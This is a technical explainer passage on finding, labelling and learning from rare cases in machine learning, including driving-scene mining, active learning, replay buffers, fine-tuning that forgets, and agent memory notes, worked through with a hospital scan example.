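They first defined 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, debris and animals, special vehicles, a "spotlight" category for selected challenging scenes, and "others". Then they wrote rules to recognise most of these categories from labels that software had already attached to the logs, such as detected objects, their tracks, their predicted movements and the map. One rule flags a vehicle that cuts aggressively across the car's lane, and another flags a route change forced by a construction closure.

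Rules like these can use only what the automatic labels record. For the spotlight category, Xu and colleagues therefore had Gemini, Google's multimodal model, search the database for scenes containing particular unusual objects. They also describe this category as manually selected, so people may have chosen among Gemini's results. Finally, human reviewers removed scenes that were not unusual. A case study on recent logs produced the following yield.

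| Stage | Miles | Share of all miles |
|---|---|---|
| All logs | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| After automated mining | 6,888 | 0.11% |
| After human review, which kept 30% | about 2,070 | 0.03% |

A precision of 30% is much higher than the 0.9% of the hospital's alarms. But nobody reviewed the 6.4 million miles that the automated step discarded, so the case study doesn't show how many unusual scenes the rules missed. If they missed half, the true share of unusual scenes would be twice the reported one.

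Xu and colleagues say their scenarios occur with a frequency of less than 0.03%. This figure is the share of miles left at the end of the process (0.032% before rounding). They did not apply it as a cut-off to individual scenes, and it doesn't measure how often any particular event happens.

As a separate check, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of scenes from several driving datasets on a scale of 0 to 100, and their own dataset scored highest. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a Gemini model had helped find some of that dataset's scenes, and the scoring instructions included complexity and risk as well as rarity.

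Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, used a different selection rule for KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 nine-second scenarios recorded in Germany. They hand-picked challenging events such as accidents and road closures, and included construction zones and bad weather. For the rest, they ranked scene types in nuScenes, an established driving dataset, by frequency and counted types outside the most common 80% of nuScenes as long-tail. Night driving qualified because about 88% of nuScenes scenes are in daylight. So did overtaking at over 100 km/h, since nuScenes has no speeds much above 60 km/h. They made an exception for ordinary intersections, where a car can reasonably do several things, to test whether models follow instructions.

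Under this rule, something that makes up 12% of a dataset, 400 times Waymo's 0.03%, can count as long-tail. Rarity also depends on the reference data. The nuScenes recordings come from Boston and Singapore, so a manoeuvre that German drivers perform every day can count as rare. The rule is useful for filling gaps in an existing dataset, but applying it to the hospital's diagnoses could leave up to 200,000 scans a year to label. For a known danger, a specific rule like Waymo's is more practical. Neither approach will reliably find a kind of event that nobody has thought to define.

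### Searching from a few examples

In active learning, a model helps choose which examples people should label. Engineers train the model on the labels they have, let it select a batch from the unlabelled pool, get that batch labelled and train the model again. The most common rule, uncertainty sampling, selects the examples whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.

Active learning can work well when the target is only moderately rare. In *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026), 5% of a pool of images showed defects, and active learning found about three quarters of the defects after people had labelled 20% of the pool. Labelling a random 20% would find about 20% of them. But if the hospital got the same result as the paper, it would label 200,000 scans to find 75 dangerous cases, or about 2,700 scans for each one, compared with 112 for each one found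 through its alarms.

A second problem with rarity is that the search has to start from known cases, which may all be alike. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested this on social media comments, of which 1.3% were hate speech against a religious group. They started with 100 labelled comments, including 50 hateful ones that all targeted Muslims. Over ten rounds, each selection method chose 1,000 more comments for labelling. They then measured how much of the test set's hate speech against other religions the final classifier recognised.

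| Method | Hate speech against other religions recognised | Against Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 2% | 10% |
| Random sampling | 17% | 49% |
| Discriminative active learning | 55% | 53% |

Uncertainty sampling did worse than random sampling because the early classifier, whose training data contained only one type of hate speech, gave the other types a low probability of being hateful. The method selects comments with probabilities near 50%, so it rarely selected those types. Discriminative active learning avoids this by training a second classifier to tell labelled from unlabelled comments, then selecting the comments that look least like those already labelled. Of the 101 hateful comments it selected, 94 targeted other religions.

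The same bias did little harm on news articles, where the classifier started with world news and had to discover sport. Uncertainty sampling reached 90% of the omitted topic, and random sampling reached 56%. Silcock and Löwe suggest that a few sports articles were enough because the classifier could already separate the news topics well. On hate speech, even the best method had precision below 20%. The hospital's finding could resemble either case, so engineers should check whether the cases they collect are more varied than the ones they started with.

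*Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (Zaher, Buisson and Joly, 2026) starts from a single positive example and five negatives. A simple classifier learns from these six images, using features from a large pretrained network. In each of 25 rounds, it proposes ten images for the user to label. It prioritises probable matches, starting with the least certain. This avoids two common failures. Selecting the most uncertain images yields mostly non-matches when the class is rare, and selecting the most certain matches yields near-copies of the first example.

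On two of three image collections, more than 80% of the images the method proposed were true matches. The share was lower on the third, a collection of plant photographs, which is closer to the hospital's problem because the median species makes up only 0.01% of the images. After 25 rounds on the plant photographs, the method had found examples from an average of 68% of the visual groups within a species. With the same features, the average was 84% to 95% on the other two collections.

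Zaher and colleagues also tested discriminative active learning, which reached only 10% of the visual groups in one collection, compared with 11% for random selection and 90% for uncertainty sampling. Very different starting conditions may explain why this seems to contradict the hate-speech result. With one known positive, nearly everything in the pool looks unlike the labelled examples, and most of it is irrelevant. The pretrained features may also have separated the image classes about as well as the news topics. If so, uncertainty sampling works when the features already distinguish the rare class, and selecting for novelty is safer when they don't, but two studies on different kinds of data aren't enough to confirm this.

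If one in five proposed scans contained the dangerous finding, the hospital would find its 50 cases by labelling 250 scans instead of 5,600. It can't count on that rate, because a small lesion may barely change the features of a whole scan. Searching with an image of just the lesion and its surroundings would probably work better.

For much larger archives, computing time also becomes a limit. In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) considered only the nearest neighbours of labelled examples as candidates for labelling. This reduced the computation needed for selection by a factor of up to 1,000, with similar precision and recall, and they applied it to a collection of 10 billion images. However, a form of the disease with no labelled neighbour may never become a candidate.

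### Grouping unknown inputs into new classes

These searches work only if someone knows what to look for. If the detector flags several hundred scans of unknown kinds, engineers can group them by similarity and then ask an expert to name each group. One common method, k-means, assigns each scan to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its scans, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The engineers have to choose k, which means guessing how many new kinds there are.

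In *OpenHAIV*, Xiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the whole process on satellite and aerial images. Their model first learned 94 classes with correct labels. It then received unlabelled images from those classes and 95 new ones, and had to detect the unfamiliar images, group them and train on the groups. Accuracy was 91% on the original classes, but only 29% to 51% on all 189 classes after the update.

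Xiang and colleagues blame noise in the discovered classes. This is plausible because the detectors' accuracy on unfamiliar images was only 55% to 64%, and their mistakes carry over into the groups. But telling 189 classes apart is also harder than telling 94 apart, and the model may have forgotten some of the original ones. Repeating the experiment with correct labels for the new classes would show how much of the loss came from the grouping.

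Grouping helps the hospital most with kinds of case that recur. If a new implant appears in 20 flagged scans, a radiologist can identify it once and then check that the other scans match. Each year, about 50 scans show kinds of case that are absent from the archive, but grouping helps much less with these because they span about 40 kinds. Scans may also be grouped for the wrong reason, such as coming from the same scanner, so an expert should approve each group before anyone trains on it.

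### What synthetic variants add

When there are too few real cases, engineers can generate more. Ordinary dashboard cameras record many rare events, but driving models need views from several cameras. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the car's movement from the front video, then generates the missing side and rear views to match that movement.

They tested the result by further training Alpamayo R1, a driving model, and running it in a simulator. The tests were closed-loop: the simulator redrew the camera views after each action, so the model's mistakes affected what it saw next. Higher scores are better.

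| Data used for further training | Score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| Ordinary driving | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary driving, plus rare events with synthetic side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Ordinary driving, plus rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Ordinary driving, plus rare events from two sources with synthetic side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Ordinary driving, rather than synthetic data, accounts for 85% of the rise in score from the first row to the third and most of the drop in collisions. The rare events with synthetic views added 0.032 to the score, about two thirds of what real views added. Liu and colleagues describe 53 test events, but the published collision rates seem to have a denominator of about 18. If so, the difference between 11.1% and zero could be only two collisions.

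The last row shows that adding more rare events doesn't always help. Adding Waymo's dataset as a second source raised scores for cyclists, unusual vehicles and work zones, but at complex intersections the score fell from 0.747 to 0.699 and collisions returned. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch in content. Their main source had 62 examples of workers or police directing traffic at complex intersections, and they found none in the Waymo data, even though Waymo's mining rules include uniformed people directing traffic. A dataset's category names therefore don't guarantee that it contains the cases an engineer needs.

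Simulated rare events may lack what makes real ones hard, depending on which part is artificial. In OpenLongTail, the event in front of the car is real and only the surroundings are generated. But if the driver swerved to avoid a cyclist approaching from the side, out of the front camera's view, the generated view could easily show an empty road. The driver would then seem to swerve for no reason, and the model might learn to do the same.

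Fully simulated events carry a greater risk, because they contain only the difficulties that someone thought to include. In the Tempe crash, much of the difficulty came from the system's changing classification of the pedestrian. A simulator that gave the driving system a correct list of objects would have left out this problem. Liu and colleagues tested only in simulation, so their results don't show how the model would perform on a road.

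The hospital could insert copies of the dangerous finding into ordinary scans and turn 50 cases into 1,000. The copies would vary in size, position and contrast, but they would all come from the same 50 patients. The model might also learn to recognise traces of the editing. To find out whether the copies help, engineers can train one version of the model with them and one without, then compare the two on real cases that were not used to make the copies.

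### Who decides what a case is

Finding candidates is only useful if the labels are right, and when true cases are rare, even a few labelling errors can corrupt the positive examples. Suppose an expert reviews the 5,600 alarms, recognises 90% of the 50 true cases and wrongly marks 1% of the others as positive. The expert will correctly label 45 true cases but also mark about 56 normal scans as dangerous. More than half of the positive examples would be wrong, even though the expert is right about 99% of the time.

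Fixing this takes little work, because only the 101 positive labels need a second opinion. If a second reader is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, about 40 true cases and fewer than one false positive will remain. But two radiologists may well misread the same scan, so biopsy results or later scans are better evidence where they exist.

A few remaining label errors can still do damage. Five wrong labels hardly matter in a class of 50,000, but they are 10% of the examples in a class of 50. Engineers often weight each class by the inverse of its frequency, as Silcock and Löwe did, which makes errors in the rare class matter more. With 50 positive and 5,550 negative scans, each positive counts 111 times as much as a negative, so one normal scan wrongly labelled positive has as much weight as 111 correctly labelled normal scans. Active learning may add to the problem by selecting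 borderline cases, on which experts are most likely to disagree. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) describes the effect of label errors on active learning as relatively unexplored.

Annotators sometimes disagree because nobody yet knows what an unfamiliar case is, rather than because one of them made an error. How a team resolves these disagreements affects what the model learns. In the hate-speech data, Silcock and Löwe counted a comment as positive only if its average hate score was high enough and every annotator agreed that it targeted a religion. This kept the positive class clean, but it put disputed comments among the negatives, where they could teach the classifier to ignore borderline cases. The hospital could instead label disputed scans "uncertain", leave them out of training and record each expert's opinion, so that it can relabel them when more is known.

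Experts can sometimes agree on what to do before they agree on what they are looking at. For Waymo's dataset, trained raters chose three possible paths for the car in each scene and scored them out of ten. They took off two points for each problem with safety, the law or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Each scene had to have at least one acceptable path, but could have several. The hospital could label a scan "needs urgent follow-up" while specialists are still debating the diagnosis.

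## Updating a model on a few rare examples

Suppose the hospital's model misclassifies a new type of implant as a fracture. A radiologist has labelled five scans that show the implant, and the search for the dangerous finding has produced 50 new cases. Engineers have to decide where to store the information from each set of scans. They can change the model's weights (its parameters), attach a separately trained module, save the cases in an external memory that software searches whenever a new scan arrives, or write an explicit rule.

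### Four places to store a lesson

| Place | Speed | Reach | Reversibility | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Days or weeks, with testing | Potentially every scan, including new variants | Return to an older version, which also removes later lessons | Loss of earlier abilities |
| Added module | Less training, but the same testing | Inputs that pass through the module | Switch the module off | Disturbs old abilities while it is active |
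| External memory | Minutes after a single case | Cases where the search finds the lesson and the model uses it | Delete the entry | The search misses the lesson, or finds it for the wrong case |
| Explicit rule | Minutes to write, longer to check | Exactly the cases that meet its condition | Delete the rule | The condition is too narrow or too broad |

For the implant, adding a memory or a rule is a sensible first step, because five scans are very few to train on and the hospital can quickly undo a mistake in either one. For the dangerous finding, updating the weights is probably better, because the finding takes too many forms for a short rule to describe.

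An image classifier can also use an external memory. Gupta and colleagues describe methods that store the average features of each class, called a prototype, and assign a new input to the class with the nearest prototype. The hospital could average the features of its five implant scans and add an implant class the same day, without training. But as with distance-based detectors, the features of implants and fractures may overlap because the network never learned to separate them. Engineers also have to recompute the prototypes from stored scans after every retraining.

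Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, accept that external memory is often the better choice for information that someone may need to inspect, correct or delete. Their objection is to calling it learning, because the model is no more capable than before whenever the relevant entry is missing. They prove that this can be costly when a model must combine things it has only seen separately. Suppose 20 findings can occur together in 190 pairs, and the right report depends on the pair. The memory gives the right answer for every pair it contains, and the fixed model gets a share a of the other pairs right with the help of retrieved examples. To reach an accuracy of t over all pairs, the memory must hold at least

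(t − a) / (1 − a) × number of pairs

If a is 50% and the target t is 90%, that is 152 of the 190 pairs. A model that learns the underlying pattern in its weights may need far fewer examples, depending on how complex the pattern is. The gap closes if the fixed model can work out the pattern from the retrieved examples, because a then reaches t. Xu, Dai and Zhang describe the evidence from real tasks as mixed. The proof also counts only the examples needed to learn, not the abilities a model may lose in retraining.

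Engineers can run an explicit rule on old cases, which gives it a clear advantage over a written note. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a language-model agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools) that stores what it learns about a game as short programs. The agent can run each program against the recorded history of the game, and a mismatch shows that the program needs revision. The hospital could likewise run an implant rule over last year's scans and list every report the rule would have changed.

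### Giving rare examples more weight

If engineers trained the model on the 50 dangerous scans alone, it would learn to expect the finding everywhere. They therefore mix in ordinary scans, but in the natural proportion the dangerous ones hardly count. The simplest correction multiplies the loss on each scan by a weight w for its class y:

loss = average of w(y) × (−ln p(y))

If the weights are inversely proportional to frequency, one dangerous scan counts as much as 9,999 ordinary ones. Few batches of 256 contain a dangerous scan, but in those that do, it counts about 39 times as much as all the other scans combined, which causes occasional, very large updates. Drawing dangerous scans more often, so that every batch contains a few, gives them the same total influence through smaller updates.

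Logit adjustment changes the class scores, also called logits. During training, engineers add the logarithm of each class's base rate π to its score f:

loss = −ln( e^(f(y) + ln π(y)) / sum over classes k of e^(f(k) + ln π(k)) )

ln π is −9.2 for the dangerous finding and almost zero for ordinary scans. To get a low loss on a dangerous scan, the network has to score the finding more than 9.2 above the ordinary class. Engineers leave out the added terms when the model is in use, so this extra margin favours the rare class. They can also correct a model that has already had ordinary training by subtracting ln π(k) from each score, which takes minutes and is easy to undo.

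Either correction trains the model as if the two classes were equally common, so its probabilities no longer match the real ones. When the corrected model gives the dangerous finding a probability of 90%, the odds are 9 to 1. The real odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%, which is just below the 0.1% at which an extra review was justified. The hospital must therefore convert the probabilities back before comparing them with a threshold. If it accepted the corrected model's top class, it would flag every scan with a real probability above 0.01%, a tenth of the level that justifies a review.

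### Protecting what the model already knows

Engineers also have to stop the new examples from erasing older abilities. Most methods add a term to the loss to do this, and each has its own weakness with rare cases.

Replay mixes stored examples into the new training data:

loss = α × loss on new examples + (1 − α) × loss on stored examples

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Some methods instead use the stored examples as a constraint. Before each update, they check whether it would raise the loss on those examples, and remove the part that would. Either way, replay can only protect what is in the buffer.

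A second approach penalises changes to important weights:

loss = loss on new examples + λ × sum over weights i of Ω(i) × (new weight i − old weight i)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and Ω(i) is the importance of weight i. With this method, the hospital doesn't need to keep old patient records. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known version, estimates importance from the squared gradient (how strongly the loss responds to a weight), averaged over the old data. That average can understate the importance of weights used for rare findings. Suppose one weight matters only for the dangerous finding, and its squared gradient on those scans is 100 times that of a typical weight on ordinary scans. Because the finding appears in one scan in 10,000, the weight gets a hundredth of the typical importance, so the penalty does little to keep it from changing.

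Distillation protects the old model's behaviour instead of its weights. The new model is trained to match the old model's probabilities on the new data, and the loss includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

loss = loss on new examples + λ × KL(new probabilities ‖ old probabilities)

But the distillation term also pulls the new model towards the old model's mistakes. Suppose the old model gave a scan a 1% chance of containing the dangerous finding, and a radiologist has since corrected the label to show that the finding is present. If λ is 1, the combined loss for that scan is lowest when the new model gives a probability of about 28%, although it should give nearly 100%. Engineers should therefore leave corrected cases out of the distillation term.

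The last approach freezes the existing network and trains only new parts. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to do this in large models. It keeps each weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new matrix = W + B × A

For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, engineers train 16,000 numbers instead of a million, and removing the module, B × A, restores the old model exactly. While the module is active, however, it affects old inputs as well as new ones. Some designs switch on a different module for each task. Gupta and colleagues point out that some of these designs work only if someone specifies which task an input belongs to, which is unrealistic in use, and that the network can grow quickly as tasks accumulate.

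Whichever method the hospital chooses, a changed model also needs a fresh check of its anomaly detector and its release tests.

### How a random buffer loses rare cases

The usual way to fill a replay buffer is reservoir sampling. The first scans fill the buffer. After that, scan number n enters with probability (buffer size)/n and replaces a randomly chosen scan already in the buffer. As *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) explains, this gives every scan seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer.

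That makes the buffer a fair sample, which is exactly the problem. A buffer of 2,000 from a year's 1,000,000 scans holds 0.2 dangerous findings on average:

2,000 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.2

Suppose a buffer keeps a random sample of 2,000 scans out of 1,000,000, and 100 of the million are of a rare type. The chance that the buffer holds none of those 100 is about (1 − 0.002)^100, or 82%. The buffer would need about 29,500 scans to have a 95% chance of holding at least one. If only five of the million scans show an implant, the chance that a buffer of 2,000 contains any of them is about 1%.

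Kim, Jeong and Kim (2020), in *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling*, tested how much this matters on photographs that each show several kinds of object. The model saw 35,072 training images once, in four groups with different objects, and kept 2,000 in its buffer. Their alternative gives class i a share of the buffer that depends on the number of examples seen so far, n(i):

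share of class i = n(i)^ρ / (sum over classes j of n(j)^ρ)

The buffer keeps classes in the same proportions as the stream when ρ is 1 and gives every class an equal share when ρ is 0. In the hospital example, if all other scans count as one class, a ρ of 0.5 would reserve about 20 of the 2,000 places for the dangerous finding. A ρ of 0 would reserve 1,000, which is more than the year's 100 cases need, so the unused places would go to ordinary scans.

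Kim and colleagues kept ρ close to 0. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Objects with over 900 training images | Objects with under 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Random buffer | 67.0 | 14.5 |
| Balanced buffer | 65.4 | 34.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 60.0 | 7.5 |
| One pass through all images together | 72.9 | 12.7 |

The balanced buffer more than doubled the score on rare objects and lowered the score on common ones by less than two points. It also did better than training on all the images together, which involves no forgetting but leaves the rare objects outnumbered, so part of its benefit comes from correcting the imbalance. Elastic weight consolidation scored low on rare objects, which fits the problem with average importance, although Kim and colleagues also had to freeze most of the network to get sensible results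 from it.

The rare objects in this test were still far more common than the dangerous finding. In addition, 2,000 images made up 5.7% of the test's training data but would be only 0.2% of the hospital's scans. A balanced buffer for the hospital would also repeat the same few cases very often. If the model replayed one stored scan for every new one, it would replay each scan in a buffer of 2,000 about 500 times a year and might memorise it.

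A hospital that retrains centrally can avoid the storage problem by keeping every scan of a dangerous condition that it is allowed to keep. It then only has to decide how often to use each scan in training. Small buffers are a bigger constraint for devices that update themselves and for services that must delete patient records.

### Choosing what to keep

Balancing requires labels, and it doesn't distinguish between the cases within a class. Priority-based buffers instead keep the examples that seem most useful. *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) ranks texts by surprise, the average negative log-probability that a language model gives to their words, and keeps the most surprising ones. A model trained on 15 text datasets in turn reached 72.1% accuracy across all of them with surprise-based replay, compared with 69.1% with random replay. Elastic weight consolidation reached only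 44.8% in earlier work, and training without any protection against forgetting reached 7.4%.

Selecting texts by surprise seems to explain little of that gain. The surprise-based buffer gave each dataset an equal number of places, while the ordinary random buffer did not. When Hazard and colleagues gave a random buffer equal places too, and updated it after training on each dataset, it reached 72.4%. Surprise-based selection with the same timing reached 73.1%. Its advantage was about 1.5 points with a larger buffer of 1,500 texts, but random selection was slightly ahead with 150 texts. Two earlier comparisons that they cite found random selection better than surprise.

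Results also depend on how surprise is measured. Ranking texts by how surprising their labels were gave an accuracy of only 61.2%, probably because the most surprising classes filled the buffer and kept others out. A hospital that kept the scans with the highest loss would also keep corrupted files and wrongly labelled scans, because their loss is high too. Some methods discard examples that the model still predicts badly after training on them, but they may also discard a finding that has only five examples.

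Another option is to choose examples by their gradients, the changes they would cause in the weights. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) reports improvements of up to 15% over reservoir sampling on uneven streams of handwritten digits. On Kim and colleagues' photographs, though, the method scored 10.5 on rare objects, compared with 14.5 for the random buffer. For a known finding, the evidence favours first reserving places in the buffer for each class, then using a priority score only to choose among cases within a class.

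Hazard and colleagues also kept a slow copy of the weights they were training. After every step, they moved the copy a small fraction of the way, such as 0.5%, towards the current weights. With surprise-based replay, this raised accuracy from 72.1% to 75.1%. The slow copy averages over roughly the last 200 steps, so a change that later batches reverse has little effect on it. This filters out noise, but it could also filter out a rare finding unless replay keeps bringing the finding back.

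### What driving models forgot

Replay can't protect knowledge that engineers have no examples of. Developers of driving systems have started to use vision-language models because these models have learned about many unusual objects from general images and text. They then fine-tune the models on driving data, where such objects rarely appear. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the earlier knowledge survives fine-tuning.

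They first had to find rare scenes. They merged 14 driving datasets that had text annotations with Waymo's dataset of unusual scenes, for which a vision-language model wrote descriptions. A language model then extracted the elements of each scene, such as a police officer or geese. The rarity of an element e is

r(e) = log((N + α) / (n(e) + α))

N is the number of images, n(e) is the number that contain the element, and α is a constant that keeps the score finite for elements that never appear. With natural logarithms and a small α, an element in one of every 10,000 images scores about 9.2, and an element in half of them scores 0.7. The rarity of an image is the sum over its elements, corrected for the number of objects:

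R = (sum of r(e)) × (k + 1) / (k × (1 − b + b × objects / average objects) + 1)

Without the correction, an image of a street with 14 common objects would outrank an image of a road with geese on it. With k at 1.5 and b at 0.75, for example, the correction lowers the total by 31% for an image with twice the average number of objects. The formula counts only annotated objects, so an object that every annotator overlooked adds nothing to the total.

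Mao and colleagues took the top 1.25% of images, about 2,500, and had a model annotate them again. After checking the annotations by hand, they kept 1,000 images as a test set. The rest of the collection became a training set of 180,000 scenes. In the test, a model lists the noteworthy objects in an image, and a language model acting as judge gives 1 point for an object clearly perceived, 0.5 for one vaguely perceived and 0 for a miss. The knowledge retention rate divides the average score after fine-tuning by the score before it:

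retention = score after fine-tuning / score before fine-tuning

Nine published driving models had retention rates from about 30% to 74%. The best, RecogDrive-8B, scored 41.3 on rare objects, compared with 55.2 for the general model it was built from. It overlooked kerbs and rocks that the general model had recognised. Its score on traffic questions rose from 42.4 to 45.5 over the same fine-tuning, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the loss.

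Models trained on more varied data tended to retain more, but the published models also differ in size, starting point and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Varied data also didn't guarantee good results. When Mao and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune six general models on their own varied data, retention was between 43% and 71%, and four of the six got worse at the traffic questions.

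Their remedy, the Drive Expert Adapter, leaves the original weights frozen and adds two parts. The first stores a set of learned prompts, picks those that best match the question and places them before it. The second contains several LoRA modules for different driving situations, and a small network decides how much to use each one. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general model with 3 billion parameters:

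| Version | Rare objects | Retention | Traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.8 | | 28.7 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Several LoRA modules | 27.4 | 74.4% | 35.0 |
| Several LoRA modules and learned prompts | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 |

The full remedy did best on both measures. It also helped on the training data of another driving model, ImpromptuVLA-3B, where retention rose from 68.4% to 76.0%, so the new training set can't fully explain the gain. But the adapted model lost a fifth of its score on rare objects, even though its original weights never changed. Freezing the weights makes an update easy to reverse, but it doesn't preserve the model's behaviour while the added parts are active. The table also does little to support the paper's claim that LoRA retains more than full fine-tuning, since the two figures differ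 by 0.3 points.

The test is limited to scoring text about still images, not driving. A model that has learned to give short driving answers might also mention fewer objects even if it can still recognise them. Qwen models both annotated the test images and judged the answers, although judges from other companies ranked the driving models in nearly the same order. The drop is still large enough to justify testing a general model on rare objects before and after fine-tuning.

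### Language-model agents that keep notes

Instead of updating the model's weights, many agent developers let the agent write notes for later tasks. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, each attempted four times. After each attempt, the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", and it could search its rules during later attempts. In one version, the agent found out only whether it had succeeded, while in another it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

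Mistral Large's average success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% when the agent learned only the outcome and 17.0% with corrections. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. A single failure was often enough to produce a useful rule, which is much faster than retraining. The rules could also be transferred between models, and Mistral did better with Sonnet's rules (28.9%) than with its own. However, when Mistral succeeded after corrections, it succeeded again on the next attempt only 65% of the time. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, ran each condition once and gave the agent feedback that was always correct.

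Repeatedly rewriting the notes can make them worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, started with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They had the model write general lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%. In a larger test on 33 puzzles with ten repeated runs, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% with it.

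Newer models that managed their own notes showed a similar pattern on a stream of puzzles:

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

At the end, only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its notes than without them. Picking the best point afterwards somewhat exaggerates the rise and the fall, but two models finished 10 points below where they had started. Each rewrite of the notes dropped details or merged lessons that didn't belong together, and later rewrites started from the damaged version. This isn't catastrophic forgetting, since the weights never changed and the kinds of puzzle stayed the same. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that an uncontrolled memory can eventually be worse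 than none.

In one experiment, agents that could choose between saving raw records and summarising them mostly saved the records, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise. But raw records pile up, and an agent can't read all of them for every task. The hospital could keep the original scans and reports permanently and rewrite its summaries from them when needed.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) separates four points at which a stored lesson can fail to help: preservation (the lesson is still in the memory), access (the search finds it), utilization (the model acts on it) and effect (the result improves). If each step worked 90% of the time when the previous one had, the lesson would help in only 66% of the cases it was meant for. Checking only that the lesson is still in the memory would miss most of these failures.

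### Lessons that are too narrow or too broad

Suppose a model mistakes an implant for a fracture, and an engineer has five labelled scans of the implant. A rule that requires the exact shape in those scans will miss the same implant in another size. A rule that suppresses fracture reports whenever there is metal near a bone would cover every size, but it would also suppress reports of real fractures near metal. If 20 scans a year show the implant and 500 show a real fracture near metal, the broad rule would prevent 20 false reports a year but could hide 500 real fractures.

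Tablan and colleagues' results show that a rule learned from one task may help little with others. With corrections, Mistral's successes rose from 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt to 23 on the fourth. But the agent attempted every task once before retrying any, so by the later first attempts its memory already held rules from most of the other tasks. Those rules made no clear difference, since the agent succeeded on 9 first attempts with memory and 6 without it. Tablan and colleagues think the tasks had little in common, in which case even a well-written rule would not have applied to other tasks.

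The hate-speech classifiers described earlier are a clearer case of learning too narrowly, because the different kinds of hate speech did have something in common. The classifier started with examples of hate speech against Muslims, and even after random sampling had added more labels, it recognised hate speech against Muslims nearly three times as often as hate speech against other religions.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements of overly broad lessons in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. They collected 355 failures by agents, across five kinds of memory, on tasks that the same agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared each failure with a successful run to look for the cause. In 41 cases the agent had applied a valid lesson outside its proper scope, and in 70 the lesson itself was wrong. One wrong lesson was that a household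 task was finished once an object stood next to a lit lamp, although the record it came from showed otherwise. Nearly half of the failures, 171, had no visible link to memory.

Lee and colleagues then linked each lesson to the record it came from and told the agent to check the record when a lesson was unclear, conflicted with another or came from a failed attempt. Wrong or out-of-scope lessons caused 13 failures with these links and 26 without them. Among tasks the agent usually solved without memory, it failed on 4.5% with the links and 6.5% with the same lessons but no links. It failed on 9.7% when it tried again without memory, because agents vary from run to run. The lessons therefore did more good than harm even without the links, but the averages don't show that lessons caused some of the failures.

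Zhang and colleagues saw summarising produce both errors. When an agent dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, the lesson interfered with neighbouring tasks. When it saw a long run of near-identical cases, its lessons fitted little beyond those cases. A hospital that writes a rule from five scans taken on one machine risks a rule that works only for similar scans. If it then shortens the rule to make it more general, it may remove the conditions that keep the rule from being applied to the wrong cases.

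The hospital can tell if the implant rule is too broad much more easily than if it is too narrow. To check for breadth, it can run the rule on a million archived scans and have a radiologist look at every report that changes. To check for narrowness, it has only five implant scans. Even if the rule works on all five, and they are a fair sample of future implant cases, it could still fail on up to 45% of those cases at the 95% confidence level. The hospital should therefore start with a narrow rule, send scans that almost meet its condition to a radiologist, and widen the rule as new variants appear.

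## Keeping the detector accurate as the model changes

An update that improves the hospital's classifier can make its anomaly detector worse. Engineers tuned the detector to the old version's features and scores, and both change when the model learns to recognise the implant. Unless someone recalibrates the detector, it may raise alarms on familiar scans and miss new diseases.

### How an update spoils detection

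Suppose pneumonia scans average 10 on one internal feature, with a standard deviation of 1. A distance-based detector stores that average and raises an alarm when a scan is more than 3 away from it. After an update, the same scans average 13. If the stored average is still 10, about half of the pneumonia scans will raise an alarm, while a scan of an unknown disease that now scores 10 will not.

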